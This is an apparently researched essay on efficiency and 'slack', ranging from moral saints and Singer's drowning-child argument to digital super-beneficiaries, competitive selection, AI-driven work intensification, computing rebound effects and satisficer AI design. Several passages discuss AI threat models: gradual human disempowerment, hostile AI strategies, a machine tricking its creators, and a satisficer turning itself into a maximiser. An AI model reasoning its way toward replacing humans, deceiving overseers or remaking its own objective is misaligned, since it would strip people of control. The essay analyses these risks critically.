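Personal projects also take time and money that could go elsewhere. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) described a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and said she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were like that. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, such a saint would spend most of their time improving other people's lives, leaving little for books, art, cooking or music. They would also take great care not to offend anyone, so they probably wouldn't have a dry, sarcastic wit.

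*Wolf on Moral Saints*, by Sider, quotes Wolf's claim that the moral virtues, when one person has all of them to an extreme degree, "are apt to crowd out the nonmoral virtues". For the saint, music is like an attribute left out of the objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the saint has a reason to give up an evening of it even if those hours would do only a little good elsewhere.

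Adams (1984), in *Saints*, thought this picture unfair to actual saints. He wrote that some joys are known only to saints, and that the people we first think of as saints, such as St Francis, were intensely interesting and rarely dull. But he and Wolf may have different people in mind. St Francis was plainly not dull, yet it's hard to believe that he spent every hour wherever it would do the most good.

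A saint could keep up the oboe in order to work better the next day, but only on the terms that the scheduler gave the carers, which means dropping it as soon as a nap proved more restorative. A saint who would do that doesn't care about music in the way that musicians do.

### Counting the process as output

One of Grace's readers noticed that if efficiency is about turning what you have into what you want, the process itself doesn't seem to be something you want. The reader saw that counting the process as part of the result would solve this, but found that awkward to work with.

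Making the good itself part of the objective works well for many of these goods. A chess program whose objective is to win for its owner will play all the moves itself. If its objective is to give him a close game, it will look for an opponent of about his strength, and it can do that efficiently or inefficiently. A couple who want a long dinner can pick a restaurant that won't hurry them. The scheduler could count the carers' time in the garden as a benefit, which would give it a reason to keep all 30 minutes after the pill is invented.

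The first difficulty is defining the score. Armstrong thought that any measure of how much fun a game is would leave something out, such as the challenge, the company or whether people want to play again. He suggested that players do better by trying different games and getting a feel for what they enjoy.

Hurka and Tasioulas offer a formula for achievement, which they call artificial but illustrative, and it shows how such a score could go wrong. Each goal that someone achieves is worth one unit, plus another for every goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7. If the same person reaches one main goal through two smaller ones, and each of those through two more, the total is

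*7 + (2 × 3) + (4 × 1) = 17*

This fits the thought that a complex achievement is worth more than a list of errands. But a system that maximised the score would put the seven goals in a single line, each merely a step to the next, for a total of 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, or 28. Getting a form stamped at seven offices in turn would score higher than the complex achievement. Hurka and Tasioulas suggest giving more credit for variety and little for repetition, which would lower the score for the stamps, but the system could still raise its score by finding seven offices with different forms.

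A better formula wouldn't help with goods that depend on why someone acts. A man's phone might tell him which friends to visit, and for how long, to make his friendships as close as possible. Even if the visits were pleasant and well timed, a friend who found out would probably be hurt, because she had thought he came to see her. The designers could add a term for sincere visits, but he would still be choosing whom to visit by the score. A defender of efficiency can consistently reply that the true output is visits that nobody made for the sake of a score, but then the phone can do its job only by not directing his visits.

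Planning spoils fewer goods than critics of efficiency tend to suggest. Parents plan birthday parties down to the minute, and the children still have fun because they aren't the ones following the plan. Planning usually spoils a good only when the people enjoying it have to keep checking how well they are doing, or when their motives are part of what others value. An efficient planner can easily give someone a free evening, but it should stop there, because the evening isn't free if the plan covers how to spend it.

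### The case against luxury

Even if games, music and unhurried time are good in themselves, they cost money that could save lives. In one version of the example, the 25 unhurried hours at the daycare centre cost £400 a day, or £100,000 over 250 working days. If a charity could save a life for £4,000, the same money would save 25 people every year, and few parents could defend the second story if they had to face those people.

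The philosopher Peter Singer made this argument in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), which he wrote during a refugee crisis in East Bengal. In his example, someone walking past a shallow pond should wade in to save a drowning child, even though it will ruin their clothes. Singer argued that people who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so, and that distance makes no difference. He noted that Australia's aid to the refugees was less than a twelfth of the cost of Sydney's new opera house.

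Singer also offered a weaker principle, which does not require people to sacrifice anything morally significant. A musician might argue that her music is morally significant. It would be much harder to argue this about clothes that someone buys only to look well dressed, and Singer thought that even the weaker principle would transform how rich societies live.

Counting the process as output gives music and games some value, but it doesn't answer him, because that value still has to be weighed against a child's life. Hurka and Tasioulas similarly concede that if winning a chess tournament is as difficult as freeing a nation from oppression, freeing the nation is still the greater achievement, and they think we should admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. Wolf's argument holds up better because it is about which lives are worth aspiring to. Someone could agree with her that a saint's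 life is unattractive and still think they should give away far more than they do.

Some luxuries are harder to defend. The economist Thorstein Veblen observed in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that a handmade silver spoon costing ten or twenty dollars may be no more useful than a machine-made one costing ten or twenty cents. He thought that if the owner learned her silver spoon was a clever imitation, it would lose 80 or 90 per cent of its value to her, including the pleasure she took in its beauty, because much of what she had enjoyed was the evidence of expense.

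The economist Robert Frank asks people to choose between living in a 4,000-square-foot house while everyone else has 6,000 square feet, and living in a 3,000-square-foot house while everyone else has 2,000. Most choose the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks' holiday while others get six and two weeks while others get one, most take the four weeks. People care more about rank in houses than in holidays. If everyone gave up some floor space in exchange for time off, nobody's rank would change and everybody would have a longer holiday. But nobody has much reason to go first, which is why Frank favours a consumption tax whose rate rises with spending.

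Cutting spending that serves only to compete for status harms almost nobody and creates slack, but such spending is hard to tell apart from spending that people value for its own sake. A couple might hold a large wedding to make their promise in front of everyone they know or to outdo a cousin, and often for both reasons. One test, which an AI system couldn't apply from the bill alone, is to ask whether the couple would mind if every wedding shrank by half. Their standing against the cousin would stay the same, but they might miss the friends they could no longer invite.

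### Welfare per unit of resource

Suppose a designer accepts all of this and gives a system the objective of getting as much welfare as possible from the available resources, counting every game, friendship and free evening. People would then face a different problem, because human beings may be an inefficient way to produce welfare.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more wellbeing out of resources than a human can. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected to utilitarianism in 1974 by imagining a "utility monster" that gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Shulman and Bostrom think conscious computer programs could really be super-beneficiaries, and describe nine ways this could happen.

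The simplest gain in efficiency would come from minds that need less energy to live. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also enjoy life more. Hunger, boredom and tolerance limit human pleasure because evolution selected for reproduction rather than happiness, and a designer could leave those limits out. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, a designer could also make minds whose wants are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist.

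Counting luxuries as output doesn't protect human luxuries. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone could break friendship down into parts such as loyalty and mutual understanding, then reassemble them in the most efficient form. They also imagine digital "super-achievers" who never lose motivation. If rounds of golf are valuable, a simulated golfer may be able to play more of them with the same electricity.

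The evidence for all this is thin. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Shulman and Bostrom cite little support for the claim that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive. The post also questions whether a mind that never tired of one pleasure would have a good life, since it might never move on to anything else. Boredom is useful if wellbeing requires a balance of goods, as some theories hold. Experts who answered the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would appear within ten years of the first digital mind. One reason they gave was that such minds would need further breakthroughs.

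In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) considers whether super-beneficiaries should replace us if they are possible. He assumes that the resources for one happy human could instead support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's wellbeing. He works out which theories would favour the exchange, assuming that only wellbeing matters and that people should do whatever has the best outcome.

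| Theory | What makes a population better | Is replacing humans an improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | More wellbeing in total | Yes |
| Averagism | More wellbeing per individual | Yes |
| Prioritarianism | More wellbeing, with extra weight for the worse off | Yes |
| Critical-level view | More wellbeing above a set level for each life | Yes, unless the level is higher than the digital minds reach |
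| Strong person-affecting view | Somebody is better off | No, but it isn't worse either |

Prioritarianism, which gives extra wellbeing less weight when it goes to those who already have a lot, doesn't help. Suppose a life counts for the square root of its wellbeing. A human with 1 unit then counts for 1, while ten digital minds with 100 units each count for 10 apiece, or 100 in total.

Hong's own proposal applies the square root to groups. If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and *x* and *y* are the percentages of resources that go to humans and digital minds, the value to maximise is

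*√x + √(1,000y)*

The best split gives humans about 0.1 per cent. If a logarithm replaces the square root, humans get half, however efficient the digital minds become. Hong leaves the choice of curve open, so his theory rules out replacing humanity but doesn't settle how much humanity should keep. It also depends on treating humans and digital minds as separate groups. If they all belong to one group, the theory reverts to something like totalism.

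Other views reject replacement by denying that people must always bring about the best outcome. Many of these views hold that nobody has a duty to give away everything they own, and that taking it from them would be wrong. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for building absolute prohibitions of this kind into AI systems, so that a system could believe a world of super-beneficiaries would be better and still refuse to kill anyone to create it. He thinks this is safer than teaching the system that humans are worth more. If that belief is false, the system might explain it by deciding that human DNA is what matters, and fill the world with unconscious creatures that have it.

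Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend replacing humans. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent while humans keep 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian who cares about total wellbeing would find the last option 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world much richer. They also want to prevent anyone from creating minds that suffer with superhuman efficiency, even if this leaves humans somewhat worse off.

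The Forum post notes that the 90 per cent figure is unexplained. Presumably extra wealth helps people less and less, but the figure depends on how quickly the benefits shrink. If a hundred times today's income gave people 90 per cent of the benefit that any amount of wealth could, then a 0.01 per cent share would be enough once the world was a million times richer. But if every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of welfare, cutting humanity's share to a ten-thousandth removes four of those increases. People would keep 90 per cent of the welfare only if there were forty increases in total, so the world would need 10<sup>40</sup> times the wealth at which life is barely worth living. The compromise could still be a good one at a lower figure than 90 per cent.

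Ordinary welfare policy could threaten humans even if nobody were trying to maximise anything. If every mind received the same basic income and digital minds could copy themselves freely, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. One reply, in the Forum post, is that governments already pay more to people with greater needs, through disability benefits for example, so they could pay humans more. Shulman and Bostrom also consider limits on copying and rules requiring anyone who copies themselves to share their one vote with the copies.

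Such rules would have to last indefinitely, because humans would rely on them while living among minds that outnumber them, think faster and could put humanity's share to more productive use. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to keep the arrangement and will pass that preference on to the minds they design.

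## How competition and rising targets use up slack

Suppose the daycare owner decides the 25 unhurried hours are worth £400 a day and restores them, while the centre across the road does without them. Each centre has 24 children, so the rival can charge every family about £17 a day less and make the same profit. Parents who think the second story and the talk at the door are worth £17 a day will stay with her. But some won't notice the difference on a tour, and others will notice but can't afford the higher fee. If too many leave, she could match the rival's fees out of her savings, but her £50,000 would cover the extra hours for only half a year.

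The owner's objective now includes slack, as the defenders of efficiency recommend, but she may still lose it because other people's choices determine whether she can keep paying for the spare hours. This differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which a robot removes what its own objective leaves out.

### The selection argument

Agents that grow by investing, such as companies, tribes or populations of computer programs, differ in how much they spend on things that don't help them compete. Those that spend less have more to invest, so they grow faster. If their branches, children or copies have the same habits, thrifty agents hold a larger share of the world's resources each year. Spending on luxuries then shrinks as a share of the total, even if no agent changes its habits.

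Suppose two populations each start with 100 units of resources and earn 5 per cent a year on them. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its income on music and free evenings, so it grows at 4 per cent. After *t* years, the second population's share of the total is

*1 / (1 + (1.05/1.04)<sup>t</sup>)*

The last column of the table shows what the second population would have if the total were capped at 200 but the shares changed in the same way.

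| Years | Share held by the slower population | Its resources with no limit on growth | Its resources if the total stays at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 38% | 711 | 77 |
| 100 | 28% | 5,050 | 55 |
| 200 | 13% | 255,000 | 26 |
| 500 | 0.8% | 33 billion | 1.7 |

If total wealth can grow, the music lovers are fifty times as rich after a century, and it isn't obvious that they should mind owning a smaller share. But they lose nearly half their wealth in the first century, and almost all of it within five centuries, if the total is fixed. The argument is therefore more worrying when agents compete for land, energy or customers than when they can all get richer.

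It also assumes that the luxuries are useless for competing. If free evenings made the second population productive enough to earn 6.25 per cent, it could spend a fifth of its income and still grow at 5 per cent. Crises can also offset the thrifty population's advantage. If it kept no reserves and lost 62 per cent of its resources in a crisis once a century, while the other lost nothing, the two would stay roughly level. But this protects only spending that helps in a crisis, such as storing grain, and not spending on musicians.

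### Where selection might lead

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom considered what would happen if this process continued among technologically advanced minds. He called agents "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing, if they enjoy the kinds of things that make human life worthwhile. Humour, dancing and art may have evolved partly because they let people show off their health and intelligence. If future minds have ways to prove their abilities that take less effort, those that only work could outcompete eudaemonic ones. In another scenario, computer copies of human minds replace parts of themselves with more efficient standard modules, until the economy is busier than ever but nobody in it is conscious.

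Bostrom offered these as possibilities, not predictions. His remedy was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could tax or restrain the agents that only work. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, so the results would depend heavily on who controlled it.

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) tells a story about rats on an island. At first food is plentiful and the rats spend their spare time making art. They multiply until the food runs short, and then one group gives up art to spend more time looking for food. The others have to do the same or starve. None of them wants an island without art, and eventually the population is as hungry as it was before giving art up.

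In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts this as one of fourteen traps in the essay. Some of them don't require inheritance or population growth. In a dollar auction, the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest bidder gets the dollar. Someone who has bid 99 cents and is outbid at a dollar will lose 99 cents by stopping, but might lose only one cent by bidding $1.01. The rival can reason the same way, so both can end up paying far more than a dollar. Competition can therefore use up people's resources without making anything cheaper or better. A piece from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) similarly argues that market competition can create waste when companies follow each other into the same products.

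In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply the selection argument to organisations that adopt AI. They note that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US output and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Businesses mostly serve people today because people buy and make most of what the economy produces. If AI systems become better than people at both the work and the decisions, companies that keep humans closely in charge will fall behind those that don't. Customers and workers could then lose influence even if no machine seizes power and no executive wants that outcome.

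The paper distinguishes two outcomes that roughly match the last two columns of the table. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth but direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. The first could lead to the second, because companies with a growing share of wealth can use it to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would be enough.

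Part of the machines' advantage comes from the law. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules for human workers, but few equivalent costs apply to AI. Governments could narrow that gap, but the loss of human skill would be harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have less reason to train for work they expect machines to take over, so their skills may decline before that happens.

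These arguments are about incentives and don't measure how much influence people have already lost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption matters because a serious disruption could slow the process or provoke a political response.

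Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, raises a different objection to AI-risk scenarios. He argues that living things evolved a drive to maintain themselves, but language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no motive of their own to compete for resources. Even if he is right, selection can still act on the companies that use the models, since they already compete.

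### What perfect competition leaves people with

When economists say that perfect competition drives profits to zero, they mean economic profit, which is what remains after subtracting what the owner could have earned elsewhere. Suppose the daycare owner could earn £40,000 a year in another job and £10,000 by investing her money in another business. If the centre leaves her with £50,000 a year after all its bills, her economic profit is zero, but she can still spend some of that £50,000 on unhurried hours, though the whole sum would pay for only half of them.

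Workers and customers can gain as well. A carer who would have taken the job for £13 an hour but earns £16 has a surplus of £3 an hour. A parent who would have paid £60 a day for a place that costs £45 has a surplus of £15 a day. Competition between centres may increase both surpluses, because centres have to attract staff as well as families.

Wages can fall to bare subsistence only if labour becomes extremely abundant. Thomas Malthus and later economists thought this would happen because people would have more children whenever they could afford them. Over the past two centuries, though, families have mostly become smaller as incomes have risen.

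Software could bring back Malthus's condition. If an AI worker costs £2 an hour to run and earns £16, its owner has a reason to keep making copies, and the extra supply pushes pay towards £2. People who do the same work would face the same wage. They could still live well from land, shares or government payments, or from jobs in which customers want a human being. But many people own little besides their ability to work, so the reply from surplus is weakest in the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

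A surplus also doesn't prevent selection, because some owners will reinvest theirs, though this may take a long time to matter. In the discussion of *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, one reader suggested that competitiveness and human values improve together at first and conflict only once neither can improve without some loss of the other. The daycare centre could improve one without giving up the other until its unused resources ran out. This pattern could help explain why people in competitive economies have gained so many comforts. If so, those gains are only weak evidence about what will happen once the easy improvements run out.

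### Competing now and spending later

The music lovers could also copy their rivals for a while by reinvesting everything. After a century they would have 13,150 units and an income of about 657 a year to spend on music. If they had instead spent a fifth of their income on music throughout, they would be spending about 50 a year by then. A patient population can keep up with one that cares only about growth, provided that the competition ends and the patient population still remembers what it wanted.

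Shulman has made this argument about the settlement of space. He imagines one civilisation that wants to fill star systems with happy people and another, which he calls the Locusts, that only wants to expand. The first can expand almost as fast if it waits until it has claimed its share before creating happy people. Its probes must carry enormous amounts of information anyway, so instructions about what to do at the end add almost nothing to the load. In his example, the instructions slow the probes by one part in a trillion, so when the Locusts have travelled ten billion light years, the other civilisation is a hundredth of a light year behind.

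Even that tiny handicap would eventually matter in an endless race, but this one ends because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach. Shulman also expects error-correcting codes to protect the instructions from the mutations that change living things. One reader accepted the argument but noted that it requires great foresight and self-control. Another asked whether a civilisation could defend what it had claimed, since defence might leave no resources for happiness.

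The alignment researcher Paul Christiano generalised this reply in 2019 as the "strategy-stealing assumption", a name he took from game theory. If humans begin with most of the world's resources and have AI systems that serve them, they can copy whatever strategy a hostile AI uses to gain influence. They should then keep roughly their initial share and can later use it for whatever they decide they want. The assumption fails if some strategies work only for agents with certain values. For example, a system that needs no food or clean air could win by making the Earth uninhabitable, and copying that strategy wouldn't help people.

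Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, looks for such handicaps in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), asking what disadvantages good values might have even after researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment. In the discussion of the talk, one reader offered two rough guesses: that there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance defenders would have the advantage in space, and that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation.

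Patience is less useful within a human lifetime. The daycare owner could cut the second story, invest the savings in new branches and bring the story back once she dominates the city, but by then the children would be adults. People also tend to keep postponing. The longer the music lovers wait, the more they can spend later, so they need a reason other than the arithmetic to stop waiting.

### Agreements that protect slack

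Alexander gives an example in which everyone would be better off if they could all commit to spending money. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if all the farms run one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches his off earns $999, while the others drop to $699 and have a reason to do the same.

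The farmers will keep their filters on if they agree to fine cheats more than the $299 gained by cheating, and can catch anyone who cheats. Enforced rules also protect slack in real businesses. The legal staffing ratio keeps six carers at both daycare centres, and neither loses customers by obeying it because the other has the same expense.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, when making them even 95 per cent selfish could make a large difference. In one version of this, a farmer on the lake counts other people's losses at 5 per cent of his own. Switching off his filter costs the other 999 farms $999 in total, which he counts as about $50. He would keep a filter that cost up to about $51 a month, but he would keep one that cost $300 only if he counted their losses at about 30 per cent. A little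 kindness can protect cheap forms of slack, and it may also make people more willing to vote for a fine.

Agreements are harder to keep when some competitors haven't joined them. A city can regulate its own daycare centres, but a country that limits the use of AI may worry about countries that don't. A world government could solve that problem, though people would have no rival government to turn to if it ruled badly.

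### Whether slack or competition produces good values

Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), argues that competition created many of the things people care about, whereas both sides so far have taken for granted that it threatens them. He considers when competition leads to values that humans would recognise. Kindness and friendship help people cooperate, anger helps them punish cheats, and curiosity helps them learn. All of these evolved in animals that competed hard to survive. He argues that slack mostly produces drift, because nothing is selecting for improvement and there are far more ways to get worse than to get better.

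He also points to plankton, which compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean without one type eliminating all the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. This is a good answer to the fear that competition makes everything identical, but it doesn't show that competition leaves slack, because thousands of kinds of plankton can coexist while none has anything to spare.

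Cooperation also depends on conditions that may not hold among AI systems. Millidge thinks that agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from one another, ways to communicate and a memory of who has cheated. A standard model shows why memory matters. Suppose two agents who trust each other each gain 3 a week. One who cheats gains 5 that week, but both then get only 1 a week because the trust has gone. If *p* is the chance each week that they will deal with each other again, honesty pays when

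*3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)*

which means that *p* must be at least one half. AI systems might remember better than people do and find it easier to check one another's intentions, so they could cooperate very well. But Millidge also thinks they might be able to calculate exactly when cheating pays. In that case, they would have no need for rules of thumb such as "don't steal", which are what people usually mean by values.

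Several readers objected that the resulting cooperation might not include humans. One noted that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world that contained only companies would be dead. Another asked how humans have treated other species, which have never had equal power. A third distinguished caring about a friend from acting friendly because it is useful. An agent that acts friendly because it is useful will betray its allies as soon as betrayal is more useful, and competition among strategic agents gives no reason to expect agents that care.

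One reader agreed that slack doesn't systematically produce goodness, but thought that no natural force does, including competition. The reply was that competition sometimes produces goodness, as it did in human evolution. The two sides are fairly close, but they still disagree about how much we can learn about machines from the human case.

The drift objection is strong against anyone who expects spare resources alone to give agents good values, but much weaker against people who already have values and want room to act on them. A carer with a free hour doesn't spend it at random. She might read to a child or phone her mother. Drift is a greater danger over many generations, when nobody checks what each new generation learns.

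The economist Robin Hanson's *The past and future of good and evil* suggests that weak selection on culture has let people drift back towards the attitudes of foragers, and that wealth, health and peace have made them unusually willing to indulge those moral preferences. Hanson treats cultural drift as a problem to solve, but someone who shares the preferences could see the same history as an example of slack doing some good.

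### Savings that turn into more work

Slack can also disappear inside a single organisation when people use the time they save to take on more work. The management researchers Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye described this in a February 2026 article for *Harvard Business Review*, "AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It". They studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed work in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 interviews across several departments.

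The company offered staff AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and worked through more of the day, often without being asked. Designers and product managers began writing code, for instance, and engineers then spent time checking and correcting it. People sent prompts during lunch or just before leaving their desks. Faster work also raised expectations about speed, which gave people a reason to rely on the tools even more.

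The study covered one company in an industry that adopts new tools quickly and had no similar company without AI for comparison, so it can't show how much of the change AI caused or how common the change is elsewhere. Some employees also enjoyed being able to do more. For someone who would rather build a prototype than leave early, AI offers another way to use her slack, but she has less choice once her manager expects a prototype every week.

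Some employers set such a target openly. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues examined 802 developers who worked under a "2×" mandate. Meeting a target like that can take more time than the tool saves. Suppose a developer completes 40 tasks in a 40-hour week, spending half an hour of each on writing code and half an hour on meetings, testing and deciding what to build. A tool that doubles the speed of writing code cuts each task to 45 minutes and frees 10 hours a week. If the employer then asks for 80 tasks, the developer will need 60 hours. Even if the tool wrote the code instantly, the other work on 80 tasks would take 40 hours.

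Counting slack among her goals gives the developer a reason to protect the 10 hours, but not the authority to do so. She can refuse the target, though that is risky if her colleagues accept it. Her employer might also prefer a lower target but worry about a competitor that has chosen the higher one. The company then passes that pressure on to her, as the daycare owner did to her carers.

### Cheaper computing and the use of energy

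The same thing can happen to energy. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power made it worthwhile to use engines for more purposes. Economists use the term "rebound effect" for the part of a saving that is lost to extra use. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises.

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, apply this argument to computing. Between 2010 and 2018, computation in the world's data centres grew by 550 per cent but their electricity use grew by only about 6 per cent, so electricity per unit of computation fell by about 84 per cent. If people had wanted no more computation than in 2010, they could have cut electricity use by the same proportion. Instead, extra computation used up the whole saving and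 a little more. These totals don't show how much of the growth happened because computing became cheaper, since people might have watched far more online video anyway.

Wiesner and colleagues argue that demand in that period eventually levelled off in each market because people have only so many hours to watch videos or search the web. They expect reasoning models to differ because they can keep improving their answers by using more computation. Even if hardware became 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times, they think developers would probably reinvest the gains in deeper reasoning and wider use.

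A simple model shows how this could happen even when returns diminish quickly. Suppose every doubling of computation adds the same amount to the value of an answer. A user who buys *n* units at price *p* gets a net benefit of

*v ln n − pn*

where *v* measures how much better answers are worth to them. The best choice is *n = v/p*, so the user always spends *v*, whatever the price. If computing becomes ten times as efficient and the price falls to a tenth, the user buys ten times as much and consumes exactly as much energy as before. The saving disappears completely, but total energy use rises only if something else changes, such as the number of users or the value of a slightly better answer. Rivalry could raise that value, because a small improvement is worth more when it decides which company gets the customer.

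The conclusion depends heavily on how demand responds. In the earlier example of a length penalty, the smallest penalty cut a model's average answer from 5,500 tokens to 1,450. Total computation would fall unless people asked about 3.8 times as many questions. Wiesner and colleagues make an argument about future demand but present no new measurements of it, so they can't rule out a smaller response. For many questions, more reasoning also adds nothing once the answer is good enough.

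To limit the rebound, they propose caps on total energy use or taxes high enough to discourage uses of little social value. Under a cap, developers could still turn efficiency gains into more computation, but not into higher energy use. The cap must be enforced on all competitors for the same reason the fish farms need a fine.

The companies that train the most capable models compete over time as well as computing power, and a lead over rivals is a form of slack. A developer six months ahead can spend several of those months on safety tests and still release its model first. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported the change that month in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". Under the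 new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer can reasonably worry that pausing alone would put a less careful rival in front. But if every developer adopted the same condition, none would be committed to pausing in a close race, because none would have a significant lead.

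## Designing machines that leave slack

Armstrong wrote in his essay on inefficiency that the world would be much safer if an AI could be content with almost achieving its goal. *Aligned AI Needs Slack*, a short post on LessWrong, makes this a design requirement. It argues that a system with a utility function, which scores every possible state of the world, has no slack because it will work towards the state with the highest score. A system that was indifferent between many states might settle on one that people could accept, and would have no incentive to trick its creators. The author did not know how to formalise this.

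One reader replied by imagining an AI that gives every state of the world a score of 3. Such an AI has no incentive either to trick its creators or to refrain from tricking them, so its behaviour depends entirely on the code that breaks ties. Another reader objected that people with plenty of slack can still be extremely ambitious. A machine can therefore have slack without leaving any for others, and the parents at the daycare centre care about their own slack, not the scheduler's.

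### Prices and floors

The obvious design is to include slack in the machine's objective, as efficiency's defenders advise. In the earlier model of the daycare centre, output *x* and slack *s* must satisfy *x² + s² ≤ 100*, and people value the total, *x + s*. The owner could give the scheduler some credit for each unit of slack it leaves. Or she could require a minimum amount of slack and let the scheduler maximise output within that limit.

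| Instruction to the scheduler | Output | Slack | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore slack | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Count slack at half its true value | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| Keep slack at 5 or more | 8.66 | 5 | 13.66 |
| Keep slack at 9 or more | 4.36 | 9 | 13.36 |
| Count slack at its full value | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |

Each of the three crude instructions recovers more than 80 per cent of what the scheduler loses by ignoring slack, even though halving the price is a large mistake and a floor of 9 is much too high. Any price between about 0.4 and 2.5 times the true value would raise the centre's total above its starting value of 13, as would any floor between about 3.7 and 9.3. The owner has this much room for error because the total changes very little near its peak.

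Pricing errors do more harm when the scheduler can exchange slack for output at a constant rate. Suppose output *x* and slack *s* are limited by *x + s ≤ 14*, and people value *√x + √s*, so that they care less about each extra unit of either. The best split is 7 of each, worth 5.29. If the owner prices slack slightly too low, the scheduler removes all of it, and if she prices it slightly too high, the scheduler produces no output. Both results are worth 3.74. A floor of 5 units of slack leads to 9 units of output, and the combination is worth 5.24. An owner who isn't sure of the right price is safer with a floor here, which may be one reason the law sets a staffing ratio instead of charging centres for each missing carer.

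Both methods depend on measuring slack. If the scheduler counts every minute without an assigned task, it can provide the full 25 hours a day as 250 gaps of six minutes, or put them all at nap time, when no child is awake to hear a story. The owner could require half-hour blocks while the children are awake, but she would have to notice the problem first. This is Goodhart's law again, with slack as the target. A rough measure is still much better than none, provided the scheduler can't easily meet it without leaving useful slack.

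### Settling for enough

A satisficer is designed to stop when its result is good enough, so its designer may not need to assign a value to slack. Whether it does stop depends on where the designer sets the threshold.

The paperclip machine in Armstrong's essay would keep counting even if its goal were only a fixed number of paperclips. Suppose it scores 1 for having made ten and 0 otherwise, and is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. If each recount halves the remaining doubt, the first raises its expected score by 0.005 and the second by 0.0025. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a machine that maximises only this score has no reason to stop. The fixed target puts no limit on how certain it tries to become. If each recount subtracted 0.0001 from its score, it would stop after six.

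The designer could instead put the threshold on the expected score. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong describes a machine whose goal is met once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten paperclips, so it has no reason to recount them. But he argues that a self-improving machine of this kind might reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser would do at least as well on the same measure, and becoming one might be easier than working out a complicated plan.

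Some readers doubted that a satisficer would bother to become a maximiser, since it has no reason to prefer that plan to any other that meets its threshold. One reader invented a case in which it would. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips, and a game show tosses a coin for her prize. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize would be only 8.5. As a maximiser she would wait for the ten, which raises the expected prize to 9. She can therefore meet her threshold only by becoming a maximiser, or at least by committing in advance to act like one.

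The example is contrived, as its inventor admitted, but any threshold that is hard to reach will push a satisficer towards maximising. By 2015 Armstrong thought the real problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined. If an easy threshold lets through 1,000 plans and ten of them are dangerous, the chance that the machine picks a dangerous one could be zero, 1 per cent or 100 per cent, depending on how it chooses.

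An output threshold removes a scheduler's incentive to cut slack but doesn't give it an incentive to leave any. If the threshold is 8, the scheduler might stop at 8 units of output and 6 of slack, for a total of 14, which is nearly the best possible. But 8 units of output and no slack would also meet the threshold.

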